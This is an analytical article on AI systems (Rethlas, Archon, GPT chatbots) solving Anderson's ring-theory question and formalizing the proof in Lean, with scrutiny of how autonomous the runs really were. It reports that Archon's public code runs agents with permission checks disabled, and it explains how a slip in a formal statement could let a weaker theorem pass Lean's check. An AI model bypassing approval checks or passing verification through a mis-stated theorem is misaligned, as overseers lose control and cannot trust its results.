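| A ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete | Anderson | In the prompt | Reduces the problem to finding one bad quotient |
| A one-dimensional Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its completion is a domain | Anderson | In the prompt | Shows that A/aA is bad |
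| A Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its generic formal fibre is trivial | Farley | Found in the broad search | Shows that A is weakly quasi-complete |
| Conditions for a complete ring to be the completion of a UFD with a prescribed generic formal fibre | Jensen | Found while working on the plans | Shows that A exists |

Rethlas found two results, and Jensen's was harder to find than Farley's. Farley's paper names the problem list in its title, so almost any search on the problem would lead to it. The title and abstract of Jensen's paper don't mention quasi-completeness, and Ju and colleagues call the result "very challenging to uncover without domain expertise".

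They go too far, though, in calling the techniques "cross-domain" and suggesting that combining them would typically take experts from different fields. Jensen's theorem and Anderson's question both concern Noetherian local rings and their completions. Farley's criterion comes close to translating one subject into the other by restating weak quasi-completeness as a condition on the generic formal fibre. A specialist in formal fibres who read Farley's paper might have seen the rest of the argument fairly quickly.

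However, all four results had been in print since 2016, and nobody seems to have published this combination in the ten years that followed. Rethlas had to connect Farley's condition with methods ring theorists already had for satisfying it, then choose a T that met Jensen's conditions and contained a non-principal prime of height one. The cone is a textbook example of a ring without unique factorization, so choosing T was mostly a matter of identifying what kind of ring would work. The combination is still a real mathematical idea, and on the team's account it came from the agent. The human contribution to the argument itself was the text of the prompt.

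### How people rewrote the proof

The preprint's first appendix contains a polished version of the proof Rethlas wrote. Ju and colleagues say that human authors reworked it "solely to improve exposition and clarity", without changing its logic. In the raw output, they changed only the formatting.

Comparing the two versions supports this description. The main calculations are the same, often in the same sentences. People added definitions and a short explanation of what each property of T is for. They also opened with the reduction to a bad quotient, whereas Rethlas built the ring first and explained at the end why it answers the question. The raw version is harder to follow but contains every step of the polished argument.

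Jiang and colleagues also print a version condensed into four steps, and do not say in their introduction who condensed it. This version contains a small mistake that is not in the raw output. Rethlas wrote, correctly, that there are as many power series over "the uncountable field" of complex numbers as there are complex numbers. In the condensed version, this became a claim about every uncountable field, which is false. A field with ℵ_ω elements, where ℵ_ω is the first infinite size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, has more power series than elements. The mistake does not affect the proof, which uses only the complex numbers.

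## The same problem given to a general chatbot

In the revised preprint, Ju and colleagues report that the web version of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI chatbot, also answered Anderson's question. It found a different counterexample, using a ring that the algebraist Masayoshi Nagata had published in 1962.

The chatbot worked without the team's skills, verifier or search engine, but it was still more than a bare language model. Ju and colleagues call the web version "itself an agentic system", and Liu lists extended thinking, web search and code execution among the features of such services.

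### Nagata's ring

The example works in *characteristic p*, where p is a prime number and adding any element to itself p times gives zero. Powers behave unusually well there. For p = 3,

(f + g)³ = f³ + 3f²g + 3fg² + g³ = f³ + g³,

and the middle terms vanish in the same way for every p. To raise a power series to the p-th power, one can therefore raise each of its terms to the p-th power.

Let k be the field of fractions of polynomials in infinitely many variables u₁, u₂, u₃, …, with whole numbers modulo p as coefficients. Write kᵖ for the set of elements of k that are p-th powers. It contains u₁ᵖ, for example, but not u₁. The chatbot's ring is

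A = kᵖ⟦X, Y⟧[k].

The elements of A are the power series in X and Y whose coefficients can all be built from p-th powers in k and finitely many of the variables uᵢ. So X + u₁Y is in A, but u₁X + u₂X² + u₃X³ + … is not. The chatbot cited Nagata for the fact that A is a Noetherian local ring with completion k⟦X, Y⟧, the ring of all power series in X and Y with coefficients in k.

By Farley's criterion, A is weakly quasi-complete if every nonzero prime ideal P of the completion contains a nonzero element of A. Let f be any nonzero series in P. Its power fᵖ is also nonzero and in P. All the coefficients of fᵖ are p-th powers, so fᵖ is in A, which proves that A is weakly quasi-complete.

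The chatbot proved the criterion instead of citing it, but it stated one half for all Noetherian local rings. Its proof of that half works only for domains, and the general statement is false for the ring of pairs (s, t) from Rethlas's failed Plan A. That ring is not weakly quasi-complete, even though every prime ideal of its completion contains the nonzero pair (0, 1). The chatbot's counterexample is still valid because A is a domain.

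### The bad quotient

To find a quotient that fails, the chatbot used the series that A lacks:

φ(X) = u₁X + u₂X² + u₃X³ + …, and w = Y − φ(X).

Although w is not in A, its p-th power is. Call it

a = wᵖ = Yᵖ − φ(X)ᵖ.

Setting a to zero in A gives the quotient B = A/aA. In the completion of B, w is a nonzero element whose p-th power is zero, and its multiples form a nonzero prime ideal, because setting w to zero leaves the ring of power series in X, which is a domain. If this prime ideal contains no nonzero element of B, then B is not weakly quasi-complete, by the approximation argument used for the ring S.

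So suppose an element F of A is a multiple of w in the completion. Then F becomes zero when one replaces Y with φ(X). Dividing F by Yᵖ − φ(X)ᵖ leaves a remainder

b₀(X) + b₁(X)Y + … + bₚ₋₁(X)Yᵖ⁻¹,

which must also become zero when Y is φ(X). The coefficients of the bᵢ involve only p-th powers and the variables u₁ to uₙ, for some n. But φ contains uₙ₊₁, uₙ₊₂ and so on, and over such coefficients it satisfies no polynomial equation of degree less than p. Every bᵢ is therefore zero, and F is a multiple of a. This makes F zero in B, as required.

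The argument also shows that a is a prime element of A, even though it is a p-th power in the completion of A. B is therefore a one-dimensional domain whose completion is not a domain, so the test in Rethlas's prompt would have ruled B out too.

According to Ju and colleagues, Nagata wanted the ring for a different purpose, as a step towards a one-dimensional local domain whose "derived normal ring" is not a finite module. The derived normal ring consists of all fractions that satisfy a polynomial equation over the domain with leading coefficient 1. It is a finite module if finitely many of these fractions generate all the others. By a classical theorem, this fails exactly when the domain's completion contains a nonzero element with a power equal to zero. B is such a ring, so Nagata's purpose was closer to Anderson's question than it first appears.

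Ju and colleagues point out that the chatbot's example, unlike Rethlas's, is explicit. But Rethlas's ring is new, to the best of their knowledge.

### What a second answer means for the claim

The chatbot's success supports the view that a model can settle this question without human guidance. If the team's skills or search engine had supplied hidden mathematical guidance, a system without them should have struggled.

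Both systems received some of the same human help. The chatbot's answer refers to "the criterion you quoted", meaning Anderson's theorem about quotients, so its prompt contained at least part of the background that Rethlas received. Ju and colleagues link to the conversation but do not print the prompt or give the number of attempts. If the prompt also ended with the instruction to prove that a counterexample exists, the chatbot did not have to work out whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

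The result weakens the case for the framework, because the chatbot needed neither Matlas nor Jensen's theorem. The comparison is not exact, since Rethlas ran on GPT-5.4 and the chatbot on the more powerful Pro version. The framework may have helped a weaker model match a stronger one, which would still be useful. Running GPT-5.4 in plain Codex on the same prompt would help test this, but the team reports no such run.

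Anderson's question also looks easier than one might expect after twelve years in print. A suitable ring had been in a textbook for 52 years when the question appeared, and after Farley's paper the first half of the proof took only a few lines. Probably few people had tried to answer it. The proof still depended on connecting the old ring to the new definitions, and as far as anyone has reported, that connection first appeared in GPT-5.4 Pro's output.

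### A question the chatbot got wrong

The team's best evidence for the framework comes from Brian Conrad's question about algebraic groups. These are groups defined by polynomial equations, such as the invertible matrices of a given size. A *one-parameter subgroup* λ of a group G assigns an element λ(t) of G to each nonzero number t, with λ(st) = λ(s)λ(t). Two of them, λ and μ, are conjugate if some g in G satisfies

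μ(t) = gλ(t)g⁻¹ for all t.

Suppose λ and μ have coefficients in a field k and are conjugate by some g with coefficients in a larger field. Must they also be conjugate by some g with coefficients in k?

For single elements of a group, the answer to the corresponding question can be no. Rotations by 90 degrees clockwise and anticlockwise are conjugate among the complex 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1, but not among the real ones. For one-parameter subgroups, experts knew the answer was yes in three easier cases, including that of *perfect* fields, which in characteristic p are those where every element is a p-th power. To the team's knowledge, the general question was not in the literature.

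Both Rethlas and GPT-5.5 Pro proved the three easier cases. The team then gave both systems the general question, taking the perfect case as known. GPT-5.5 Pro enlarged k by adding the missing p-th roots, used the perfect case to find a g over the larger field, and claimed that a g must then exist over k. That last step relied on a false statement. GPT-5.5 Pro correctly concluded that the answer is yes, but Ju and colleagues call its proof "completely wrong". It failed again when they gave it the three easier cases first.

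Rethlas took 44 minutes, with GPT-5.5 as the generator and GPT-5.4 as the verifier. It stopped looking for a counterexample after working out a small example where the answer was yes. It then drafted two plans for a proof and dropped one because of a possible gap. It found the structure theory needed for the other in a survey by Conrad and Gopal Prasad. The proof was correct except for a faulty citation, which experts later fixed.

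This time the framework did better than a more powerful version of the model, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. Using the literature may have helped Rethlas. Its proof relies on several published theorems about groups over imperfect fields, while GPT-5.5 Pro's proof cites no literature.

### Two later comparisons

In the November 2026 notes, Liu uses a table to compare results with and without Rethlas on Conrad's question and two newer problems. "Model alone" in the table means the web interface at its strongest setting.

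One of the newer problems is about *matroids*, which record the subsets of a finite collection that are independent, in the way that vectors can be. Each matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, and a 2017 conjecture held that all the zeros of these polynomials are real and negative. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, gave this conjecture to Rethlas running on GPT-5.6 Sol. After 4 hours and 59 minutes it had a counterexample, a matroid on 114 points with the polynomial

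1 + 13t + 7t² + t³,

which has two zeros that are not real. Rethlas's verifier had rejected an earlier draft because a key lemma lacked a necessary assumption, and the generator repaired it. In this case, then, the loop of writing and checking visibly improved the proof. The web version of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not reach a complete solution in two prompts.

The other problem is the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, which had been open for over 55 years. The Manin constant compares two natural ways of setting the scale on an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve whose points can be added together. The conjecture is that for certain "optimal" curves the constant is always 1 or −1. According to Liu's table, GPT-6 Astra alone "needed many rounds of human guidance", while Rethlas, running on the same model, produced a proof from the problem statement.

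*On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) gives a fuller account, which makes the gap look smaller. The first proof did take many prompts, and the turning point was a human suggestion to consider global properties such as rational points. But Nie then started a fresh session of GPT-6 Astra in plain Codex, from files in which the agents had proved only a weaker result. Nie gave no mathematical guidance in the prompt, but told the agent that the old route was wrong and that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed. The agents found a cleaner proof, which became the basis of the paper.

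Knowing that a proof exists helps, but much less than many rounds of guidance would. The table omits this run because it doesn't fit Liu's definition of "model alone." Rethlas also had help from OSVerify, a separate, stricter proof-checking agent that it used as its verifier. Chi and colleagues add that the models may have learned the key idea from a paper by Hongbo Yin during training, although they found no sign that the agents read the paper during the runs.

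### How much the comparisons can show

Anderson's question, where the chatbot succeeded, is not in Liu's table. Adding it gives four problems.

| Problem | Who chose it | Without Rethlas | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's question | The team, from the 2014 list | GPT-5.4 Pro: correct, one answer published | GPT-5.4: correct, one run published |
| One-parameter subgroups | Brian Conrad suggested it | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong twice, with different prompts | GPT-5.4: "overall plausible"; GPT-5.5: correct apart from a citation |
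| Matroid polynomials | Cheng and Liu, from a 2017 conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete after two prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct, one run reported |
| Manin constant | Nie began the work | Several models: correct after many prompts; GPT-6 Astra in Codex: correct after one prompt with a hint | GPT-6 Astra with OSVerify: correct, one run reported |

Four problems are too few to measure how much the framework adds, especially without repeated runs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one success against one or two failures may be partly luck. Rethlas's advantage may also come partly from working longer, since Liu roughly estimates that a chat takes minutes and Rethlas takes one to five hours.

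The choice of problems can also bias a comparison. Liu describes another case, also about matroids, in which Ronnie Cheng mentioned over lunch that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the main results of a new paper, and then agreed to let the team's systems try. They tried the problem only after the chatbot had failed, so the chatbot could not have won this comparison. Rethlas also failed, but Danus, a larger system in which several Rethlas agents work together, solved the problem in about five days.

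Liu acknowledges that evaluation of such systems is "still largely empirical", and expects stronger models to take over the simpler parts of a framework, including detailed skills and retrieval tricks. Anderson's question may be an early example, if GPT-5.4 needed the skills and Matlas to find a proof that the Pro version could find without them.

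## How Archon formalized the proof, and where people stepped in

Archon started from the proof that Rethlas's verifier had accepted, and in about a week it produced a Lean project that compiles with no steps missing. Ju and colleagues call this "fully autonomous" and name a single human intervention, downloading some papers. But elsewhere in the preprint they mention several other things people did for Archon, and they don't always make clear whether these happened in the same run.

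### Planning, proving and reviewing

Archon runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team wanted to give the agent tools and advice and otherwise let it organize its own work. But in long sessions, as failed attempts and pessimistic notes built up in its context, the agent became less likely to persist with hard lemmas. The team therefore split the work between two agents. A *Plan Agent*, which works in a fresh context, breaks the project into tasks and gives advice on them. A *Lean Agent* writes the code for a limited task without having to track the project's whole history.

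The work goes through three phases. The first is *scaffolding*. The Lean Agent reads the informal proof, divides it into files, and states the definitions and lemmas in Lean. Wherever a proof belongs, it writes `sorry`, which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A toy example would be

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning, and later proofs can use the theorem as if it were proved. The agent can therefore check that its lemmas together imply the main theorem before it spends hours proving any of them. The finished code for Anderson's problem follows the informal argument closely. For instance, the step in which q has height one is a lemma called `contraction_height_one`.

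In the *proving* phase, the Lean Agent replaces each `sorry` with a proof. When it gets stuck, it reports to the Plan Agent, which reconsiders the strategy and sets a revised task. Several Lean Agents can work at once on missing proofs that don't depend on one another. In the last phase, *verification and polish*, Archon confirms that the project compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, which Lean would accept without proof. It then simplifies the code and pulls out lemmas that might be useful elsewhere.

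The agent relies on LeanSearch throughout to check whether Mathlib, which has over 267,000 theorems, already contains one it can use. It usually queries Google's Gemini model for quick mathematical advice and reserves Rethlas for larger obstacles.

The team added a third agent after testing Archon on two problems from the First Proof benchmark. On harder projects, the agents sometimes forgot what they had tried and repeated failed approaches, and they had trouble finding material in a growing collection of references. The team shortened each round of work and had the agents summarize every session. A *Review Agent* now reads the recent summaries together, since a stall may only become visible over several sessions. It doesn't edit the Lean code. Its reports help the Plan Agent decide when to change strategy and give "human experts a clearer view of progress", so the team evidently expected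 people to follow a run, even if they didn't intervene.

Archon can work unattended for long periods. In the team's public code, frenzymath's *Archon*, the main loop runs with Claude Code's permission checks turned off, so the agents can execute commands and edit files without anyone's approval.

### What the run produced and what it cost

The finished project has 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files and took about 80 hours of agent running time. It includes results from six papers, by Anderson, Farley, Jensen, Heitmann, Loepp and Chevalley. Chevalley's theorem, that complete local rings are quasi-complete, is part of the background to Anderson's question, but the counterexample doesn't depend on it.

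About 15,000 of the lines, more than three quarters, deal with the construction behind Jensen's theorem. Rethlas could cite that theorem and check its conditions in a few sentences. Archon had to prove it, including the parts Jensen took from Heitmann and Loepp, because none of this was in Mathlib. Most of the formalization therefore translates mathematics published from 1993 to 2006, and a much smaller part covers the argument Rethlas put together. This made it important to supply Archon with papers.

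The team used three Claude Code subscriptions at $200 a month each, and the run took up roughly 70% of each account's quota for one week, which is worth about $100 in total. That figure reflects Anthropic's subscription pricing more than the amount of computing the job took. For the two First Proof problems, the team paid for each call to the model, which came to about $24 or $25 per hour of running time. At that rate, 80 hours would have cost around $2,000, although the comparison is rough because the number of agents working in parallel may have differed.

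The code is a complete proof but isn't ready for Mathlib. Individual proofs often run to hundreds of lines, and the auxiliary lemmas tend to be fragments of longer proofs rather than statements others could reuse. Many names don't follow the library's conventions. Ju and colleagues say that bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards would take considerable human effort.

### The mistake with Zorn's lemma

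Archon filled the two small gaps that Rethlas's verifier had let through. It worked through the coefficients term by term to show that any power series that vanishes under the substitution x = uv, y = u², z = v² is a multiple of x² − yz. For the number of elements in T, it used an existing Mathlib lemma about infinite sizes.

The construction of the ring A was much harder. Its stages outnumber the whole numbers, so Jensen numbers them with *ordinals*, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. *Transfinite recursion* defines something at every ordinal using a starting stage, a rule for getting from each stage to the next, and a rule for "limit" ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor. At limit ordinals, Jensen takes the union of all the earlier rings.

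During the construction, each ring must have fewer elements than T, so that some elements of T satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation over the ring built so far. An infinite ring has only as many polynomials as elements, and each nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots in T, so the roots can't include every element of T. This argument no longer works once the ring is as large as T.

In its first attempt, Archon used Zorn's lemma instead of recursion. The lemma guarantees that a collection has a maximal member, one that nothing else in it exceeds, if every chain of larger and larger objects in the collection has an upper bound there. It was a natural choice because it can replace an infinite construction with a single step, but it gives no information about the intermediate stages, which matter here. A long chain of small rings can have a union as large as T, and then the union isn't an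 upper bound of the right kind.

Archon also mistakenly treated any set with fewer elements than T as countable, meaning that its elements can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. T has as many elements as there are real numbers, so this assumption is the *continuum hypothesis*, which the usual axioms of mathematics don't prove.

Both errors showed up as failures further along. Archon could not establish the bounds it needed on the sizes of the rings, and some properties broke down at the limit stages. According to Ju and colleagues, it worked out the cause without human guidance and then rebuilt this part of the project over several sessions. In the new version, each stage comes with a record of the previous stage, the relation between the two rings and a bound on the number of elements. At stage α, the bound is

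max(ℵ₀, |{γ ≤ α}|),

where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers and the other term counts the stages up to α. Since every stage in the construction has fewer predecessors than T has elements, the rings always stay small enough.

As Ju and colleagues point out, the source papers contain no warning against these mistakes. But the papers' instructions are to define the rings recursively and take unions at limit ordinals, and the first attempt departed from them. The recovery is impressive enough to outweigh the error, though Lean helped, because the false step about countable sets kept later lemmas from being proved there.

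### A way around Krull domains

In the other example, Archon correctly departed from the papers on a single step of Jensen's construction, which goes back to Heitmann's 1993 paper.

Let R be the ring built so far, and suppose that some c in R can be written as

c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂,

with y₁ and y₂ in R but x₁ and x₂ only in T. The final ring A has to contain coefficients of this kind, or its completion will not come out as T. The step therefore adds x₁ and x₂ to R, and the result still has to be a unique factorization domain (UFD). One may assume that y₁ and y₂ have no prime factor in common and that neither x₁ nor x₂ satisfies a polynomial equation over R. Now take two rings,

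R₁ = R[x₁, 1/y₂] and R₂ = R[x₂, 1/y₁],

where the brackets list what one adds to R. Both contain x₁ and x₂. In R₁, for example, x₂ = (c − x₁y₁)/y₂. Both are UFDs as well, because adding a variable or some reciprocals to a UFD gives another UFD. The ring for the next stage is essentially their intersection.

An intersection of two UFDs need not be a UFD. The cone from Rethlas's proof gives an example. Its ring consists of the polynomials in u and v whose terms all have even degree. This ring is the intersection of two larger rings, one that allows division by u² and another that allows division by v². Both larger rings have unique factorization, but the intersection doesn't, because u²v² factors both as (uv)(uv) and as u²·v².

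Heitmann gets past this by showing that R₁ ∩ R₂ is a *Krull domain*. In such a ring, you can count how many times each of certain "primes" divides a nonzero element, and only finitely many of these counts are nonzero. The whole numbers have one such count for each prime number. Mathlib had no definition of Krull domains, so an agent following Heitmann would have had to build a good deal of theory first.

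Archon instead used Irving Kaplansky's criterion that a domain is a UFD exactly when every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element. A proof for R₁ ∩ R₂ along these lines can be short. Let P be a nonzero prime ideal of the intersection, and suppose first that P contains y₁y₂. Then P contains a prime factor p of y₁ or y₂ in R, say of y₁. This p is a prime element of R₁ and has a reciprocal in R₂. If p divides a product ab in the intersection, it divides a or b in R₁, and the quotient also lies in R₂ because p has a reciprocal there. So p is a prime element of the intersection.

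If P does not contain y₁y₂, allowing division by y₁ and y₂ turns R₁ and R₂ into the same UFD and P into a nonzero prime ideal of it. That ideal contains a prime element. Removing any factors that come from y₁ and y₂ gives a prime element of the original intersection that lies in P.

Kaplansky's criterion is a textbook result and was very likely in the training data of the model behind Archon. Ju and colleagues say that it does not explicitly appear in any of the papers used in the project. Archon's contribution was to identify it as a fit for both the problem and the library. Choosing a proof because the library supports it is a large part of the work for people who formalize mathematics. The folder with this part of the code is called `KrullDomain`, so Archon may have set out to follow Heitmann and switched approach later.

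### What people did for Archon

In both versions of the preprint, Ju and colleagues write that "the only human intervention" was downloading paywalled PDFs that Archon couldn't get and putting them in the project's reference folder. Archon then converted the files into text and organized them. The team says the human's part required no mathematical judgment.

The other human contributions are scattered through the preprint.

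| What people did | When | Mathematical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded paywalled papers | For the Anderson run | None, according to the team |
| Prepared paper references, with help from an agent | At the start of a project | Not stated, but the team assigns the task to "human experts" |
| Adapted the skills and prompts to a project, and told the Plan Agent to follow references it could trust | No date given | Some, if a person decided which references to trust |
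| Told Archon to persist with a particular missing proof | "In practice", with no project named | Perhaps a little |
| Wrote a proof blueprint | For a side experiment late in the Anderson run | A great deal |
| Reviewed a short statement of the final theorem | For the final check | Enough to compare the definitions |

The first two entries may describe the same act. Archon's reference folder has one text file for each of the six papers, and somebody could have assembled those papers just by following citations from Rethlas's proof. If Archon asked for the papers and a person only downloaded the ones behind paywalls, then "human experts prepare paper references" overstates what the person did. But if an expert read around the subject and chose which papers to give the agent, that expert exercised mathematical judgment, even if it was before the agent began work.

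Either way, the papers were a valuable input. Archon spent most of its effort on the construction in Jensen, Heitmann and Loepp, and would have had to reconstruct a difficult argument without their text. In its advice to users, frenzymath calls the text to be formalized "the single most important input after the Lean project itself". But downloading a PDF takes only a minute, and anyone with a university library account could have done it, so it hardly counts as labour.

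The prompts are harder to reconcile with the word "only". Ju and colleagues write that skills and prompts "can be customized per project", and that "in our experiments", telling the Plan Agent to follow the steps of a trusted reference greatly reduced the time it spent on unpromising alternatives. They don't say which experiments, but the passage is in their account of the changes they made between the First Proof problems and Anderson's, so the instruction probably applied to the Anderson run.

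If someone wrote the instruction before the run began, the two statements are consistent, because writing it was part of the setup, like building Rethlas's skills, and not an intervention in the run. But the team could only have known that the instruction saved time by seeing Archon work without it, perhaps on another project, but possibly on this one. The failed attempt with Zorn's lemma is the sort of detour that would lead a supervisor to write "follow the paper". If somebody did so halfway through the run, the PDF downloads were not the only intervention. Nothing in the preprint shows that this happened, and Ju and colleagues say that Archon corrected the mistake without guidance.

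### What a log of human actions would settle

A dated record of everything people did would answer most of these questions. It would have to include more than chat messages, because frenzymath also lets users influence Archon by leaving a hint in a file for the Plan Agent, writing a comment next to a particular proof for the agent working on it, or editing the prompts and skills. These options come from a June 2026 version of the code, released after the Anderson run, so the details may have been different in the spring.

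The hint file would be poor evidence on its own because the Plan Agent clears it after reading it, so an empty file at the end of a run shows only that nobody left a hint in the last round. Comments in the Lean files last longer, although someone could delete them. The best evidence would be the agents' session logs and a saved history of the prompts and references, with the time of each change. An outsider could use these to tell who chose the papers and when, whether anyone changed the instructions after work had begun, and how many times someone stopped and restarted the agents. The record should also cover any earlier attempts at the same formalization, because a run that needed no help is weaker evidence if the team abandoned other runs that needed it.

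The log would also have to distinguish what people did from what software did. In the notes to an earlier release of frenzymath's *Archon*, the team recommends replacing the fixed loop with another AI agent, such as OpenClaw, that supervises Claude Code. This agent can decide when to plan or prove and can restart crashed sessions. It can also detect when the model stops trying, for example after reporting that Mathlib lacks what it needs, and send it back to work with better hints. The team reports stronger results with this arrangement but does not say there whether the Anderson run used it. If it did, software may have provided much of the encouragement and redirection a person would otherwise have given, which would support the claim of autonomy. The supervising agent can also rewrite prompts with the user's permission, so a "customized" prompt could be one that the agent wrote and a person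 only approved.

Lean users have asked for this kind of detail before. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's online conversations, they questioned the people behind Gauss, a formalizing agent from the company Math, Inc. The answers showed that the phrase "human supervision" had covered a good deal of mathematical work. Auguste Poiroux explained that it had meant refining the statements and proofs in the blueprint when the agent struggled with them. People had also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. The mathematician Daniel Litt then asked how much of the blueprint people had written.

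Some projects can publish their logs. *Clawristotle*, by Vilin97, presents two Lean formalizations that AI agents and mathematicians made together, and links to a collection of the agents' logs. One of the two is the mathematical physics project that Ju and colleagues cite as an example of greater human involvement, in which a single mathematician guided the agents over ten days.

### The two First Proof problems

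The team's earlier work gives some idea of what they mean by "fully autonomous". Archon formalized OpenAI's informal proofs of Problems 4 and 6 from First Proof, a set of problems whose answers were not public when AI companies tested their systems on them. Problem 4 took about 50 hours and $1,200, and Problem 6 took about 30 hours and $750.

One mathematician oversaw both runs, spending around twenty minutes about once every 24 hours reading Archon's progress reports and unfinished Lean code. If the agents worked more or less continuously, that comes to one to two hours for both problems together. After each run, somebody spent about five more minutes reading the final statement and the main definitions.

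The team still describes the formalization of Problem 6 as fully autonomous, because the mathematician watched and gave no help. That's a reasonable use of the phrase, but "fully autonomous" in this preprint doesn't mean that nobody was watching. Ju and colleagues give no similar schedule for the Anderson run. Somebody may well have been reading its reports too, especially as the team had just added an agent that made them easier to follow.

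On Problem 4 the mathematician did step in, with one sentence. The proof needed a fact about where the roots of a polynomial lie. Archon tried to obtain it from Rouché's theorem, a result in complex analysis that counts the roots inside a region, but Mathlib doesn't have that theorem. After a long period without progress, the supervisor wrote "Use Vieta's formulas." These express the coefficients of a polynomial in terms of its roots, as in

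(t − r)(t − s) = t² − (r + s)t + rs.

Archon turned the step into an algebraic calculation and finished it within an hour.

The hint contained only three words of mathematics and no proof, and any student who has taken algebra knows the formulas. It helped because the person who gave it judged that the analytic route wasn't practical with the library as it stood. Archon made a similar choice by itself elsewhere in Problem 4. The informal proof applied the residue theorem, another tool from complex analysis that would have required a lot of new theory in Lean. Archon instead used a classical algebraic identity, the Euler–Jacobi formula, which gave the answer directly. It could find such alternatives, as it later did with Kaplansky's criterion, but not reliably.

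The code from these runs has also been useful for later work. frenzymath's *Archon FirstProof problem6 augmentation* describes using Archon to formalize two new proofs by Ingo Althöfer that improve a constant in Problem 6. The original proof gave a lower bound of ε/256, and Althöfer's give ε/20 and 3ε/40. Archon formalized both for about $50 in total, but Althöfer supplied the new mathematics and much of the Lean code already existed.

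### One checkpoint, two branches

Late in the Anderson project, Ju and colleagues directly tested the effect of human help. Three proofs were still missing, all related to showing that the intersection of subrings described above is a UFD. The team made two copies of the project in this state. A human supervisor gave Archon a written blueprint for the proof in one copy, while Archon continued without help in the other.

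The blueprint contains a seven-step proof, a supporting lemma, and a suggested way to define Krull domains in Lean. The plan is to first show that R₁ and R₂ are Krull domains, which makes their intersection one too. The next step is to recover unique factorization by allowing division by y₁y₂ and studying what changes.

| | With the blueprint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2 hours 12 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |
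| Sessions | One | Two |
| Method | Kaplansky's criterion | Kaplansky's criterion |

The branch without help took about 70% longer. Yet even when Archon had the blueprint, it didn't follow the blueprint's main suggestion. It continued the approach it had already begun, which used Kaplansky's criterion, and took from the blueprint only the observations useful for both methods. Ju and colleagues don't list these observations, but two likely ones are that the prime factors of y₁ and y₂ remain prime in the intersection, and that the intersection becomes a UFD once division by y₁y₂ is possible. The short proof sketched earlier uses both.

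Ju and colleagues conclude that the human text sped Archon up by supplying intermediate results. They may be right, but one pair of runs can't establish this, since the 91-minute gap could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the time a person spent writing the blueprint. If that was more than 91 minutes, the guided run took more human time than it saved in machine time.

The result also reveals little about human help in general. The blueprint proposed a route for which Mathlib lacked the foundations, which a good mathematician might suggest but an experienced Lean user might not. The hint about Vieta's formulas, by contrast, was very short and well suited to the library. Ju and colleagues say that the most effective help comes from a formalization expert who can judge which route is practical in Mathlib.

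The unguided branch's completion matters more for the claim of autonomy, because one success is enough to show that Archon could finish those three proofs from that checkpoint without a blueprint. Ju and colleagues state in both versions of the preprint that the main experiment did not use the blueprint, so the published code presumably comes from the unguided branch or a separate continuation.

However, the test covers only the end of the project. The unguided branch ran for less than four hours, while the whole run took about 80. Both branches started with the same files, prompts and references from the checkpoint, so any earlier human influence would have helped them equally and would not show up in the comparison. Testing the whole claim would require restarting Archon from Rethlas's proof several times, with the papers and prompts fixed in advance, and counting how often it finished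 the formalization.

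## What people checked and what the computer checked

Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it, so a successful check is no evidence that Archon worked alone. But the check affected how much mathematics people had to read before they could trust the result.

### What a compiled proof guarantees

When a Lean project compiles with no steps missing and no added axioms, the kernel has checked every step from Lean's three standard axioms to the main theorem. One axiom treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one governs quotients, and one is a form of the axiom of choice, which Jensen's construction needs. A reader who accepts these axioms and trusts the kernel can know that the formal theorem is true without following any of the 19,448 lines.

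The formal theorem may still differ from the one people had in mind. According to Lean's reference manual, a check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. The kernel can't test this, because what Anderson meant isn't part of its input.

The definition of a weakly quasi-complete ring shows how easily the two could come apart. Its Lean version has five parts.

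| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A : ℕ → Ideal R` | A is a sequence of ideals A₀, A₁, A₂, … |
| `Antitone A` | Each ideal lies inside the one before |
| `(⨅ n, A n) = ⊥` | The intersection of the ideals is zero |
| `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s` | For every k there is some s such that |
| `A s ≤ maximalIdeal R ^ k` | Aₛ lies inside Mᵏ |

In Mathlib, an `Antitone` sequence goes down and a `Monotone` sequence goes up. If Archon had written `Monotone` here by mistake, the ideals would grow and their intersection would be the first one, A₀. If that intersection is zero, A₀ is zero and lies inside every Mᵏ. Every local ring would therefore count as weakly quasi-complete, and the main theorem would show only that some Noetherian local ring is not quasi-complete. Mathematicians already knew that (the ring S of fractions of polynomials in X and Y is an example), but the kernel would still have accepted the proof.

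If Archon had made the same slip in both definitions, every local ring would also have been quasi-complete, so the main theorem would have been false and Archon could not have finished the proof. Slips are dangerous when they leave the theorem true but make it easier to prove.

Leaving out the word "Noetherian" would have been another such mistake. The two definitions in the code apply to any local ring, so only the main theorem requires the ring to be Noetherian. Without that requirement, Rethlas's failed Plan C works. Let R be the ring of power series in a new variable t, where the constant term lies in S and the other coefficients are fractions of polynomials in X and Y. Let N be the set of series in R with constant term zero, and let M be the maximal ideal of R.

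Any series n in N can be written as

n = Xᵏ · (n/Xᵏ),

where n/Xᵏ is also in N. Since X is in M, all of N lies inside Mᵏ for every k. Next, suppose an ideal contains a series f whose constant term is not zero. Each n in N equals f times n/f, and n/f is again in N, so the ideal contains all of N.

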